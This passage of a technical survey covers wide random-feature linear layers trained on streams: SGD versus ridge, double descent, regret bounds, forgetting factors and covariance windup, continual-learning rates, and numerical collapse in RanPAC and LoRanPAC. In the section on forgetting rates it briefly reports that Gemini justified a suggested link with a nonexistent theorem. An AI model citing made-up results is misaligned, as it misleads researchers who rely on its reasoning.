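Using the final weights instead of the average speeds this up, if the step size falls towards the end to suppress noise. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a schedule that reduces the step size in stages. They point out that the error from the initial weights then falls exponentially along strong directions, but only polynomially under ridge regression. According to *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021), SGD is never worse than ridge regression on a broad class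 of problems if it gets logarithmically more examples, while tuned ridge regression sometimes needs quadratically more examples to match SGD.

That advantage is not universal, since Wu and colleagues show that either method can be much worse than the other, depending on the linear regression problem. When the variances follow a power law, ridge regression does worse if the signal is heavily concentrated in the strongest directions, and SGD does worse if much of it lies in weak ones. Wu and colleagues also prove that early-stopped gradient descent on stored data is never more than a constant factor worse than ridge regression. It is not always better than one-pass SGD, but it is at least as good, up to a constant factor, when the variances decay quickly and without abrupt drops. If the stream can be stored, several passes with early stopping therefore often make better use of limited examples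 than a single pass.

Initial weights are also a problem in weak directions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a related bound in which directions with variances below roughly 1/(ηn), up to logarithmic factors, essentially keep their initial weights. Starting at zero is therefore as important on a stream as on a fixed dataset.

### Double descent under SGD

Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021) seem to contradict the finding that SGD has no peak. In *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, they bound the error of averaged one-pass SGD on random features. With a constant step size, their bound on the noise part of the error grows like p/n up to p = n, then falls like 1 + n/p.

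The difference comes mostly from the assumptions about the features. Zou and colleagues allow any spectrum. In their main examples with infinitely many features, the variances decay from one direction to the next and don't depend on n, so there is no width to vary. Liu and colleagues let the width p, the number of examples n and the input dimension grow in proportion, and divide the features by √p. Averaged over the random features, the covariance then has one direction with a variance of order 1, and the others all have the same variance, of order 1/p. Putting this flat spectrum into the bound of Zou and colleagues gives nearly the same curve. With a constant step size, nearly all directions count as strong when p is well below n, which gives a noise term of about p/n. When p is well above n, nearly all count as weak and the term is about n/p.

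So the two theories agree. Averaged SGD can have a hump in its noise error near p = n if the features have equal variances, but the hump's height is of order σ², whereas the peak of the minimum-norm fit has no upper limit. The table above, which follows the latest weights of a single layer over time, shows no hump.

The experiments of Liu and colleagues are weaker evidence for a peak on a stream, because neither tests a single pass from zero. In the first, on 600 images of the digits 3 and 7, averaged SGD peaked at the same width as the minimum-norm fit. But since SGD made only one pass, they started it near the minimum-norm solution, with noise added, so the peak could have come from the starting point. In the second, on synthetic data, they started from a constant vector and made 50 or 100 passes, which brings SGD close to the fixed-dataset case.

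*A Dynamic View of the Double Descent* (Borkar, 2025) suggests another way the error of constant-step SGD could fall, rise and fall again as examples accumulate. SGD first descends quickly along the strong directions, and much later along the weak ones. In between, movements in the two sets of directions are similar in size, and the weights zigzag around their average path. This zigzag is essentially deterministic, so its effect accumulates faster than that of random noise and can raise the error for a while. Borkar describes the argument as partly rigorous and partly qualitative. It can't apply to features of equal variance, because SGD learns them all at the same speed. Still, a temporary rise in error on a real stream doesn't necessarily mean that the data have changed.

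### Regret and effective dimension

The formulas so far assume independent examples from one distribution. Online learning theory drops this assumption and uses regret, which is the total squared error of the predictions, each made before its target arrived, minus the total squared error of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. The inputs can be arbitrary, and the targets can be any values between −B and B.

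A small change to RLS gives a strong guarantee of this kind. Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2019), in *Efficient online learning with kernels for adversarial large scale problems*, analyse a method known as the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, which adds the squared prediction for the new input to the ridge objective before predicting. This is the same as dividing the RLS prediction by 1 + φᵀPφ, a number that RLS computes anyway. The division pulls predictions towards zero when the input lies in unfamiliar directions. The regret against any fixed weights w is then at most

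λ‖w‖² + B² Σ log(1 + sᵢ/λ),

where the sᵢ are the squared singular values of all the features in the stream. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that the forecaster's regret is optimal up to constant factors. Ordinary ridge regression has a similar guarantee if one clips its predictions to a range known in advance.

For a layer of fixed width, the sum of logarithms is at most of order p log n, which is useless when p is 100,000 and n is 1,000. Jézéquel and colleagues show that it is also at most a logarithmic factor times the effective dimension,

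Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ),

which is roughly the number of directions in which the data outweigh the penalty. After 1,000 examples from the layer with 10 strong and 100,000 weak directions, there are about 10 values of sᵢ near 1,010 and 990 near 10. With λ = 300, the effective dimension is about 40. Additional features raise the guaranteed regret only to the extent that they raise these singular values.

The guarantee is still loose on well-behaved data. If the best weights have a squared norm of 1 and the targets are never larger than 3, it allows an average regret of about 0.7 per example in this case, not far below the excess risk of the null predictor. With 10,000 examples and λ = 1,000, it allows about 0.2. The stationary theory predicts far smaller errors, so regret bounds are mainly useful when the stream may violate that theory's assumptions.

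Work on kernel regression also suggests how much width is enough. For regression with a Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many features, Jézéquel and colleagues replace the kernel with a fixed set of features chosen in advance. When the inputs have few dimensions, a set about as large as the effective dimension raises the logarithmic part of the bound by only 50%. The features must be well chosen, and a random set may need to be larger.

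### Replay and the return of interpolation

One-pass SGD usually leaves old examples only partly fitted, but replaying them can restore an exact fit. In the two-example case, NLMS with γ = 1 left an error of 0.75 on the first example. A second round through both examples reduces this to 0.19, and each further round divides it by four, so the weights converge to the minimum-norm solution. Peng and Vidal show that for two examples the speed of convergence depends on the squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors, which is ¼ here, so nearly parallel examples take many more rounds.

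In one step, the affine projection algorithm moves the weights to the nearest point that exactly fits the newest example and a buffer of stored ones. Peng and Vidal prove that if the buffer holds all past examples and the weights start at zero, the weights after every step are the minimum-norm solution. In that case, the layer goes through the same peak as it would under RLS with a tiny λ.

A limited buffer can also cause trouble. Suppose a layer of independent Gaussian features receives fresh blocks of b examples and fits each block exactly, starting from its current weights. Each block removes a fraction b/p of the existing excess risk on average and adds σ²b/(p − b − 1) of amplified noise. The excess risk therefore settles at

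σ²p/(p − b − 1).

At a width of 1,000, this is about σ² for single examples, 2σ² for blocks of 500 and 10σ² for blocks of 900. A replay buffer keeps some examples from one step to the next, so the formula isn't exact for it, but fitting the buffer involves inverting the same kind of matrix. A ridge penalty or fewer passes over the buffer prevents the exact fit.

On a stationary stream with frozen features, RLS gains nothing from replay, because w and P already contain all the information from past examples needed to compute the ridge solution. Replay is more useful when the layer is too wide for P to be stored. Keeping the number of passes small then helps, because repeated steps on a stored example can fit the noise in its target.

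### Comparing widths by predict-then-update error

A stream provides its own test data. The predict-then-update error on example t is

eₜ = yₜ − wₜ₋₁·φₜ,

where wₜ₋₁ are the weights before the layer learns from that example. Peng and Vidal call it the a priori error. On a stationary stream of independent examples, the average of its square is the noise variance plus the excess risk of the current weights, so there is no need to set examples aside. With replay, one has to record the error before the example enters the buffer.

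The error after the update is no substitute for the error before it. NLMS with γ = 1 makes the error after the update zero at every width, and RLS divides the original error by 1 + φᵀPφ, so the fit appears to improve most where the features are least familiar.

Predict-then-update error is the best basis for comparing widths on a stream, because it covers the whole procedure, including the step size or penalty. One runs the candidate widths side by side on the same examples, tunes each separately, and averages each width's squared errors over a recent window. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, an average over 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 4.5%. The difference between two widths' averages is usually more precise, because both contain the same target noise.

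An average over the whole stream can be misleading because it includes the early period when wide layers are still learning. The results also depend on when the window falls. In the table, SGD with the larger step is ahead after 2,000 examples but far behind after 10,000, while RLS with a tiny λ does very badly after 990 examples but beats both versions of SGD after 2,000. The comparison should therefore run for about as many examples as the layer will have learned from when its predictions are needed. If two widths then perform almost equally well, the narrower one is the better choice, since doubling the width doubles the computation per example for NLMS and quadruples it for RLS.

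## Updating when the data change over time

The update rules in the previous section assume that every example comes from the same distribution. RLS gives the oldest example as much weight as the newest. If the true weights change after 10,000 examples, a layer with far fewer than 10,000 features needs about 10,000 more examples to move halfway to the new weights. When the inputs drift, or the relation between features and target does, the layer has to discount old data even if its features stay frozen. How fast it discounts old data determines the sample size n in the theory.

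### Sliding windows

The simplest approach is to refit the layer to the latest N examples at every step. This keeps the ratio p/N fixed, so a layer with p near N stays at the error peak however long the stream runs. On a growing dataset, the peak is temporary because the number of examples n eventually exceeds p.

With independent Gaussian features, the fixed-dataset formulas apply with n = N. For a window of 500 examples and a width of 550, noise adds (500/49)σ², or about 10σ², to the error. Doubling the width to 1,100 cuts this to 0.83σ² but raises the lost signal from 9% to 55% of r². With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the excess risk falls from 2.64 to 0.75. Using the best ridge penalty again works better than adding width, giving an excess risk of 0.43 at width 550 and 0.67 at width 1,100.

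The two examples used earlier, with features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and targets 3 and 0, show how fitting only the examples in a window can discard useful information. If the window drops the first example, the minimum-norm weights return to zero. Suppose the next example has features (1, 1, 0) and target 3, consistent with the true weights (3, 0, 0). The new fit is (2, 1, −1), which predicts 1 for the dropped example instead of 3. Keeping all three examples would have determined the true weights exactly.

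A longer window loses less signal and averages out more noise, but it responds more slowly to drift. Suppose the true weights take a random step of average squared length q after each example. If N is much larger than p, the excess risk is roughly

σ²p/N + qN/3,

which is smallest at N = √(3σ²p/q). With σ² = 0.25, q = 0.0001 and 100 features, the best window is about 870 examples. Four times as many features require a window only twice as long, so widening the layer brings p closer to N even if one retunes the window.

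Drift in the inputs can also move the threshold, which depends on the number of strong directions. A window of 500 examples may be safe while the inputs vary along 50 strong directions, but test error may peak once new kinds of input raise that number to nearly 500.

### Forgetting factors

A forgetting factor β reduces the weight of old examples gradually. RLS then minimises

Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱ(yᵢ − w·φᵢ)² + βⁿλ‖w‖²

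after n examples. The update needs only two changes:

g = Pφ/(β + φᵀPφ)

P ← (P − g(Pφ)ᵀ)/β.

The memory length is usually given as 1/(1 − β), which is 500 examples for β = 0.998. According to *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020), performance is often extremely sensitive to β, and engineers typically find values between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

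In a narrow layer, a forgetting factor and a window behave similarly. Under the random drift above, the lowest excess risk is about σ√(pq) with the best forgetting factor and 15% higher with the best window.

In a wide layer they differ greatly, because a forgetting factor never removes an example completely and the starting penalty fades along with the old data. Once that penalty has gone, a standard random-matrix approximation for independent Gaussian features of variance 1 gives a noise cost of

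σ²[u/(1 − e⁻ᵘ) − 1], where u = p·ln(1/β) ≈ p(1 − β).

This has no peak, but also no second descent. It is about σ²u/2 for a narrow layer and σ²(u − 1) for a very wide one. The same approximation gives the number of examples the layer needs to learn half of a sudden change in the true weights.

| Width p | Noise cost, window of 500 | Lost signal, window of 500 | Noise cost, β = 0.998 | Examples to learn half of a change, β = 0.998 |
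|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25σ² | 0% | 0.10σ² | 370 |
| 550 | 10.2σ² | 9% | 0.65σ² | 500 |
| 1,100 | 0.83σ² | 55% | 1.5σ² | 690 |
| 10,000 | 0.05σ² | 95% | 19σ² | 5,000 |

At a width of 10,000, the memory depends on the width rather than on β. The layer has enough weights to fit roughly the last 10,000 examples almost exactly, and it does, because even an old example with a tiny weighting determines the fit in directions that newer examples do not constrain. In effect, the layer is always fitting p examples with p weights. A window removes all trace of the old rule after 500 examples at any width, but it loses signal.

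Keeping a constant ridge penalty prevents much of the damage. With r² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and 10,000 features, a penalty of only 1 lowers the excess risk on an unchanging stream from 4.8 to about 0.7. The fast RLS update cannot maintain such a penalty, because doing so changes P in all p directions at every step. An alternative is to re-solve the weighted regression using the last several thousand examples.

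### Covariance windup

The forgetting factor has a second problem, which control engineers call covariance windup. Each step multiplies P⁻¹ by β and adds φφᵀ. In a direction where the inputs have stopped varying, nothing replaces what the multiplication removes, so P grows by a factor of 1/β per step.

With β = 0.99, an entry of P that starts at 1 reaches about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. If the next input has a component of just 0.1 in the neglected direction, and the layer's prediction is off by 0.5 because of noise, the update changes the weight in that direction by about 5.

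Predict-then-update error is a poor indicator of whether the inputs still vary in every direction. Goel and colleagues prove that, when a fixed rule generates the targets without noise, this error goes to zero whether or not the inputs keep varying in every direction. In one of their examples, a two-feature input varies for 2,500 steps and then stays constant. With β = 0.9, one singular value of P⁻¹ decays to zero after the input becomes constant.

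The standard condition for avoiding windup is persistent excitation, which requires the inputs to cover every direction within each stretch of some fixed length. Covering p directions takes at least p examples, so a wide layer can meet this condition only slowly. Goel and colleagues' limit on P under this condition grows roughly like β⁻ᵖ when the stretch is p examples long. For β = 0.99, this factor is about 500 million at a width of 2,000 and 10⁴³ at 10,000. The random-matrix approximation gives φᵀPφ an average of eᵘ − 1, which grows similarly. Double-precision arithmetic fails long before values reach 10⁴³, even if the inputs are perfectly varied.

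Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, propose forgetting only in the directions that the current input covers. For a single output, their update is

P⁻¹ ← P⁻¹ − (1 − β)P⁻¹φφᵀP⁻¹/(φᵀP⁻¹φ) + φφᵀ.

They discard inputs that are too small to carry reliable information, then prove upper and lower bounds on P that do not require persistent excitation. The weights do not change in directions in which the inputs have no component. This is correct if the target has not changed in those directions, and if it has, no update rule could detect the change from these inputs.

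Other remedies vary β over time or periodically reset P. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, analyse many such variants together and prove that the error in the weights eventually stays below a fixed limit if the noise and the drift in the true weights per step are both bounded. The limit grows with both bounds. The proof again assumes persistent excitation, so the result is most useful for narrow layers.

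### An overparameterised RLS for time series

Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye's *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) presents a recursive least squares method for layers with far more features than the window has examples. The method maps recent values of a series to random Fourier features and maintains the minimum-norm fit to the latest N examples.

When an example arrives, the method finds the part c of its feature vector that lies outside the span of the window, and adds ec/‖c‖² to the weights, where e is the prediction error. When the oldest example leaves, the method removes the component of the weights along the direction that only this example determined. It stores the features as a product of an orthogonal and a triangular matrix, which limits rounding errors. Each update takes time proportional to Np rather than p², because the weights always lie in the span of the N examples.

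The first test used an artificial series in which each value is a fixed nonlinear function of the previous value, plus uniform noise. The features came from the last seven values, the window held 20 examples, and the method made 10,000 updates.

| Width | Mean absolute test error | Mean condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 3.17 | 21.5 |
| 20 | 820 | Infinite |
| 32 | 1.57 | 15.5 |
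| 128 | 0.62 | 6.0 |
| 16,384 | 0.54 | 5.1 |

The error therefore peaked at p = N and stayed high there for the whole stream, as the theory predicts. Beyond the peak, the error kept falling as width increased, as expected when extra random features bring the fit closer to a fixed infinite-width limit. But the series follows the same rule throughout, so this test contains no drift.

The experimenters then added a forgetting factor of 0.9 within the window. The error at p = 20 rose to about 79,000, while the results for every width from 32 upwards did not change to four decimal places. A forgetting factor inside a window cannot help a layer wide enough to interpolate it, because the layer already has zero error on every example in the window and reweighting those errors changes nothing.

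The method was also tested on two real series, one-minute euro–dollar exchange rates from late 2025 and 15-minute electricity consumption in Portugal from 2011 to 2014. The layer had 8,192 features computed from 20 past values, and β was 1, so only the window discarded old data. The baselines were kernel RLS, which corresponds to infinitely many features, and linear RLS on the raw values, both with a small ridge penalty. Each method's window was tuned on eight validation periods, and the method was then tested on five others.

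| Method | Window, currency | Error, currency | Time, currency | Window, electricity | Error, electricity | Time, electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overparameterised RLS | 21 | 1.359 | 1 | 21 | 1.010 | 1 |
| Kernel RLS | 421 | 1.356 | 1.70 | 761 | 1.011 | 1.28 |
| Linear RLS | 272 | 2.329 | 0.02 | 272 | 0.952 | 0.002 |

The errors are mean squared errors, and the times are relative to the overparameterised method. This method matched the accuracy of kernel RLS and took 22% to 41% less time, but on the electricity series linear RLS was more accurate and about 500 times faster. Raising the width from 2,048 to 8,192 reduced the error by only about 1% on each series and made the method take six times as long.

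Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye conclude that overparameterisation does not slow tracking and lets the layer react more fluidly to sudden changes. Their experiments do not establish this, because none of them measures recovery from a known change and the comparison includes no naive forecast, such as repeating the last value. The layer can adapt quickly because its tuned window is short, at 21 examples. The width only makes a window that short usable without a penalty.

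### The dispute over twelve-month windows

An even more extreme case comes from finance. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou predicted monthly returns on the US stock market with random Fourier features, refitting the model on short rolling windows. Their largest model had 12,000 features and a window of 12 months. They reported that investment performance improved with the number of features, as measured by the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation).

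Nagel objected in 2025, in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, that such a model learns almost nothing from 12 examples. Any minimum-norm prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets,

φᵀΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y,

and the weights depend on how similar the current input is to each past one. The economic variables used as inputs change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent. The forecast then resembles a recency-weighted average of the past year's returns. Investors already know this as momentum, the strategy of buying after prices have risen. Nagel argued that the model would produce the same strategy in a market where returns tended to reverse, and would lose money there.

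A simple case shows how the average arises. Suppose the features of any two different months have inner product a, and each month's features have inner product a + b with themselves. The minimum-norm forecast then gives each of the N returns the same weight, a/(Na + b), whatever the returns were. With N = 12 and a = b, each weight is 1/13.

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) tested a related explanation by comparing the 12,000-feature model with an intercept-only model, which always forecasts the window's average return. When the means of features and returns were subtracted first, the unpenalised large model's portfolio returns had a correlation with those of the intercept-only model of 0.82 before 1975, 0.91 after 1975 and 0.86 over the whole period. The paper concludes that the large model's slopes shrink towards zero, which leaves the historical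 average. In this report's terms, the layer has become the null predictor plus an offset. The two strategies are similar but not identical, since a correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained.

Kelly and Malamud continued to defend complex models in *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), which uses the same kind of set-up, with up to 20,000 random features. It derives a lower bound on the true predictability of returns from a fitted model's performance. A wide layer fitted on a short window can indeed miss most of a real signal. But the bound supports the claim that a signal exists, not that the 12-month model found it.

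Every linear fit forecasts with a weighted average of past targets, so that alone is no objection. Nagel's more specific criticism is that the targets have almost no influence on which strategy the model adopts. One can check this by shuffling or reversing the targets within each window, or by comparing the layer's forecasts with those from an intercept alone and from a recency-weighted average. A wide layer that does no better than these has gained nothing from its features, even if its error falls steadily with width.

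### Tasks learned in sequence

Data can also change in blocks, such as one customer's data followed by another's. Suppose the layer trains on each block, or task, until it fits exactly, starting from the weights that the previous task left. Let X be the new task's feature matrix and y its targets. Gradient descent then ends at

w ← w − X⁺(Xw − y),

which is again the exact fit closest to the starting weights. In geometric terms, training projects the weights onto the task's solution set. NLMS with γ = 1 does this for tasks of one example.

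Unlike a refitted window, this procedure keeps what it learned earlier in directions that the new task leaves alone. Width increases the number of such directions, which reduces forgetting but also slows adaptation. Take again blocks of b examples with independent Gaussian features, but let the true weights change by an average squared length of q between blocks. The excess risk after each fit then gains a term for drift and settles at

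q(p/b − 1) + σ²p/(p − b − 1).

With b = 500, this is 1.2q + 1.8σ² at a width of 1,100 and 19q + 1.1σ² at 10,000. The wider layer is better only if the drift is very small compared with the noise.

Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, prove that width can protect performance on an old task when a model learns a new one. They use the hidden-variable model described earlier, with d hidden variables and a noise-free target θ·z. Task A has n examples. Task B has the same targets, but a random rotation of the feature space changes its inputs. This imitates a common benchmark that scrambles image pixels.

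If p is at least 20n, n is at least d and the features are not too noisy, then with high probability the error on task A after training on both tasks is at most

(72√(d/n) + 96√(n/p))‖θ‖².

The null predictor has an error of ‖θ‖². The first term drops below this only when n exceeds 5,184d, and the second only when p exceeds 9,216n. With 10 hidden variables, meeting both conditions requires more than 51,840 examples and about 480 million features. At those sizes, the sum of the two terms is still above the null error. The theorem therefore shows how forgetting scales with width, but it cannot be used to choose a width.

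Actual forgetting in this model is probably far smaller than the bound allows. Task B's data span a random n-dimensional subspace, so fitting them removes on average a fraction n/p of the weights learned for task A. At p = 20n, with few hidden variables and a strong signal, this shrinks the predictions for task A by about 5% and adds roughly 0.25% of the null error to the error on task A. The second term of the bound allows 21 times the null error.

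The more serious limitation is the random rotation, which makes the strong directions of the two tasks almost perpendicular in a wide layer. With a frozen network, new inputs often vary along the same strong directions as the old ones. If the old task needs a weight of 1 along such a direction and the new task needs −1, training on the new task overwrites the old weight at any width. Goldfarb and Hand suggest that a useful next step for the theory would be to study tasks that split a dataset by class.

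### Forgetting rates that do not depend on width

Other results apply to any number of tasks, which may share strong directions, as long as one set of weights solves them all. Forgetting is defined here as the average loss of the current weights on the training examples of all earlier tasks. Older bounds on forgetting for k tasks in random order were proportional to (p − r)/k, where r is the average rank of a task's feature matrix, so they gave no useful guarantee for very wide layers.

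*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on p. Half the squared distance from w to a task's solution set is a smooth function of w, and one gradient step of size 1 on it lands on the solution set. Fitting a task is therefore a single SGD step on this modified loss, so theorems about the final weights of SGD also apply to forgetting. The first bound obtained this way shrank slowly, like k^(−1/4), because earlier theory covered only averaged weights or smaller steps.

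Several papers then improved the rate. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) reached k^(−1/2), and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) reached k^(−3/4). Dereziński and Dong used two AI models to obtain the best possible rate, 1/k, in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Gemini suggested a link to operator theory but justified it with a nonexistent theorem, and ChatGPT then proved the inequality they needed.

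Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, had already reached 1/k by a different route. They add a penalty on changes to the weights, so that task t minimises

½‖Xw − y‖² + (λₜ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖².

Over k tasks, a well-chosen constant penalty gives a rate of (log k)/k, and a penalty that increases from task to task gives 1/k. Taking fewer gradient steps on each successive task has a similar effect to increasing the penalty. The constant penalty is R²(ln k − 1), where R² is the largest squared singular value of any task's feature matrix. With 1,000 tasks and this penalty, the weights move at most about 14% of the way to each new task's solution in any direction.

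The last column of the table gives the number of tasks after which each rate falls to 0.01, ignoring constants.

| Source | Training on each task | Rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues | Exact fit | k^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Attia and colleagues | Exact fit | k^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Levinstein and colleagues | Constant penalty | (log k)/k | 650 |
| Levinstein and colleagues | Increasing penalty | 1/k | 100 |
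| *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* | Exact fit | k^(−3/4) | 460 |
| Dereziński and Dong | Exact fit | 1/k | 100 |

Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof and an explicit constant. Starting from zero, expected forgetting after k tasks is at most

10R²‖w*‖²/k,

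where w* solves every task. Their proof compares the actual sequence of weights with copies that skip one task. Because the tasks are independent random draws, a copy that skips one of t tasks has the same distribution as the weights after t − 1 tasks. This limits how much the error can change from one task to the next.

The bound does not contain p, but it can still depend on width through R². For tasks of 500 examples with independent features of variance 1, R² is about (√p + √500)². If ‖w*‖² = 1, the loss before any training is about 250 per task. The bound falls below this after about 120 tasks at a width of 1,100, but only after about 4,600 at a width of 100,000. The bound is independent of width only if the added features leave both the largest singular value and ‖w*‖ roughly unchanged, as when they add only a tail of small singular values.

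### Noise, shared solutions and task order

All the rates in the table assume that some set of weights fits every task exactly. With generic features, such weights exist as long as the total number of examples is at most p, even if the targets are noisy. For example, a layer of width 100,000 can fit 200 noisy tasks of 500 examples each. But as the total approaches p, fitting all the noise requires very large weights. This makes ‖w*‖² in the bound very large too, so the error peak also appears in the guarantee.

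When no single solution fits every task, the weights never converge if each task is fitted exactly. Schliserman and Koren's more general theorem includes a noise term that is proportional to the step size and does not shrink as tasks accumulate. Removing it requires smaller steps for longer streams of tasks. An increasing penalty also shortens the steps, so it may remain useful for noisy tasks even though the theory no longer requires it for noise-free ones. Levinstein and colleagues prove their rates only for the noise-free case.

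Presenting tasks in random order matters just as much. Evron and colleagues note that under an arbitrary order, forgetting may never go to zero, even when the tasks have a shared solution. They also show that under a random order, forgetting vanishes over a long sequence even if no task repeats. Data that drift steadily in one direction do not arrive in random order, and if the target itself changes, old and new tasks have no shared solution.

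In that case, low forgetting is the wrong goal. An increasing penalty would eventually hold the layer to a rule that no longer applies, whereas a constant one lets it keep adapting. Forgetting measures the loss on earlier tasks, while predict-then-update error measures the loss on the next one, and a layer can do well on either and badly on the other. If old inputs may return, one should track both errors for each candidate width, measuring forgetting on a held-out sample from earlier periods. If they will not return, one should choose the width and the window or forgetting factor by predict-then-update error alone.

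## Adding a wide random layer to a frozen network

A pretrained network has a fixed number of output features, often fewer than 1,000. One can give the final layer more features by inserting a random layer after the frozen network and training only the linear map on top. Several methods for learning new classes in sequence do this, with widths from 10,000 to 100,000. Their experiments test the regression theory on real images and also show that rounding error, which the theory leaves out, is a problem.

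### The procedure

*RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that the later ones build on. It used a vision transformer, an image network that turns each picture into 768 features x.

1. Draw a p × 768 matrix P of independent Gaussian numbers once and never change it.
2. For each image, compute φ = max(0, Px), which sets negative entries to zero. This nonlinearity is known as ReLU.
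3. Add φφᵀ to a running p × p matrix G, and add φ to a running sum cⱼ for the image's class j.
4. After each batch of new classes, compute wⱼ = (G + λI)⁻¹cⱼ for every class, and predict the class with the largest wⱼ·φ.

Adding a class requires only a new sum, and earlier images add nothing to it because their target for that class is 0. The order of the images does not affect G or the sums, so after the last batch the layer is the ridge solution for the whole dataset, as with RLS. Accuracy still falls as classes are added, because there are more of them to tell apart. Giving old and new images equal weight is right in these tests because the old classes never change.

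Without the nonlinearity, Px would contain only linear combinations of the original 768 features, and any linear rule on Px would also be a linear rule on x. McDonnell and colleagues confirmed that extra width brought no benefit in this case. With ReLU, the random features also reflect interactions between the original ones. The 768 features have about 295,000 pairwise products, too many to use directly. In a test with 100 of the features, a random layer recovered most of the information in their pairwise products.

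The random layer, at a width of 10,000, raised average accuracy across seven datasets by 3.1 points over the same classifier on the original features. RanPAC can also start with first-session adaptation, which trains small added modules inside the network on the first batch of classes and then freezes them.

### Why the exact fit collapses

In *LoRanPAC*, Peng, Agterberg and colleagues (2024) increased the width to 100,000, more than the number of training images in any of their eight datasets. They first tried the minimum-norm fit, using a singular value decomposition that they updated with each batch of classes. The eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ, which are the squared singular values of the features, ranged from 10⁻⁵ to about 10¹¹.

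ReLU accounts for much of the upper end of the spectrum. Its outputs are never negative, so they share a large positive mean. For any image, the squared mean of the random features is 1/π of their mean square, so a single direction holds about a third of the features' total squared length. Peng and colleagues measured an effective rank below 3, which fits this calculation.

The exact fit worked for the first tasks. When eigenvalues of about 10⁻⁵ appeared, the training error rose sharply and the test accuracy collapsed. On three datasets with 200 classes each, the final accuracy was between 0.4% and 0.9%, while guessing gives 0.5%. Double descent cannot explain this, because an exact fit has zero training error even at the peak in test error, whereas here the mean squared training error could exceed 10¹⁰.

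This happens because computers store only a limited number of digits, about seven in single precision and 16 in double precision. Take two examples with features (1, 0.0001, 0) and (1, 0, 0.0001). The matrix ΦΦᵀ has 1.00000001 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are about 2 and 0.00000001. Single precision rounds the diagonal to 1, which makes all four entries equal. The smaller eigenvalue becomes zero, so the matrix no longer has an inverse.

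Rounding errors grow in proportion to the largest numbers involved. With a largest eigenvalue of 10¹¹, the errors in ΦΦᵀ are in the thousands in single precision and about 10⁻⁵ in double precision, so an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁵ is unreliable in both. Decomposing the features directly is more accurate, but the error is still about 0.02 in single precision, which is larger than the smallest singular value, 0.003.

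The fit then divides by these unreliable numbers, because the minimum-norm weight along direction vᵢ is (vᵢ·c)/σᵢ², where c = Φᵀy. An error of 0.001 in vᵢ·c changes this weight by 100 if σᵢ² is 10⁻⁵, but by 10⁻⁸ if σᵢ² is 10⁵.

The smallest eigenvalues are probably zeros that became nonzero through rounding error. One spectrum had no eigenvalues between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. When Peng and colleagues removed the ReLU, at most 768 eigenvalues could be nonzero in exact arithmetic, but the computed spectrum had small nonzero values in place of the zeros.

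Updating the inverse matrix after each batch, as RLS does, led to errors that built up over the stream and lowered accuracy. RanPAC avoids this by storing only sums and solving the equations afresh each time, but it needs a large penalty λ. With λ at 0 or 1, its test accuracy could be close to zero although its training error stayed small, while λ = 10,000 could work well. If the sums are in single precision, a penalty of 1 is far smaller than their rounding errors and has almost no effect.

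### The truncated update

LoRanPAC drops the weakest directions before fitting. It keeps the k largest singular values and sets

ŵ = Σ_{i≤k} [(vᵢ·c)/σᵢ²] vᵢ.

Unlike ridge regression, truncation either keeps a direction in full or removes it. In the two-example case from the first section, dropping the weaker direction leaves the weights (½, ½, 1), which predict 1.5 for both examples instead of 3 and 0.

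When a new batch arrives, LoRanPAC multiplies each stored direction by its singular value, puts the results in one matrix with the new feature vectors, and decomposes that matrix. It then keeps the k strongest directions, where k is 75% of the number of images so far, up to a limit of 10,000 or 20,000 depending on the dataset. The class sums c still include every image in full. A last step makes the stored directions exactly perpendicular again, because rounding errors gradually tilt them.

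Dropping 5% of the directions was enough to keep accuracy stable. But a layer that drops directions no longer fits every training example exactly, so LoRanPAC's success is not evidence that interpolation is harmless on these datasets.

Repeated truncation could lose more and more information. Peng and colleagues prove that the stored matrix differs from the true ΦᵀΦ by exactly the sum of the parts discarded at each step. Let a be the sum over tasks of the largest eigenvalue discarded at each, and let γ be the smallest eigenvalue now kept divided by the largest one discarded earlier. For one output with Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a very large γ, the expected mean squared training error is at most about

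2‖w*‖²a/n + σ²(1 − k/n).

The first term is signal lost in the discarded directions, and the second is noise the layer does not fit. The full bound also has terms that grow with the number of tasks divided by γ. If truncation discards only eigenvalues of about 10⁻⁵ in each of 1,000 tasks, a is about 0.01 and γ can be as large as 10¹⁰, so truncation adds almost no error.

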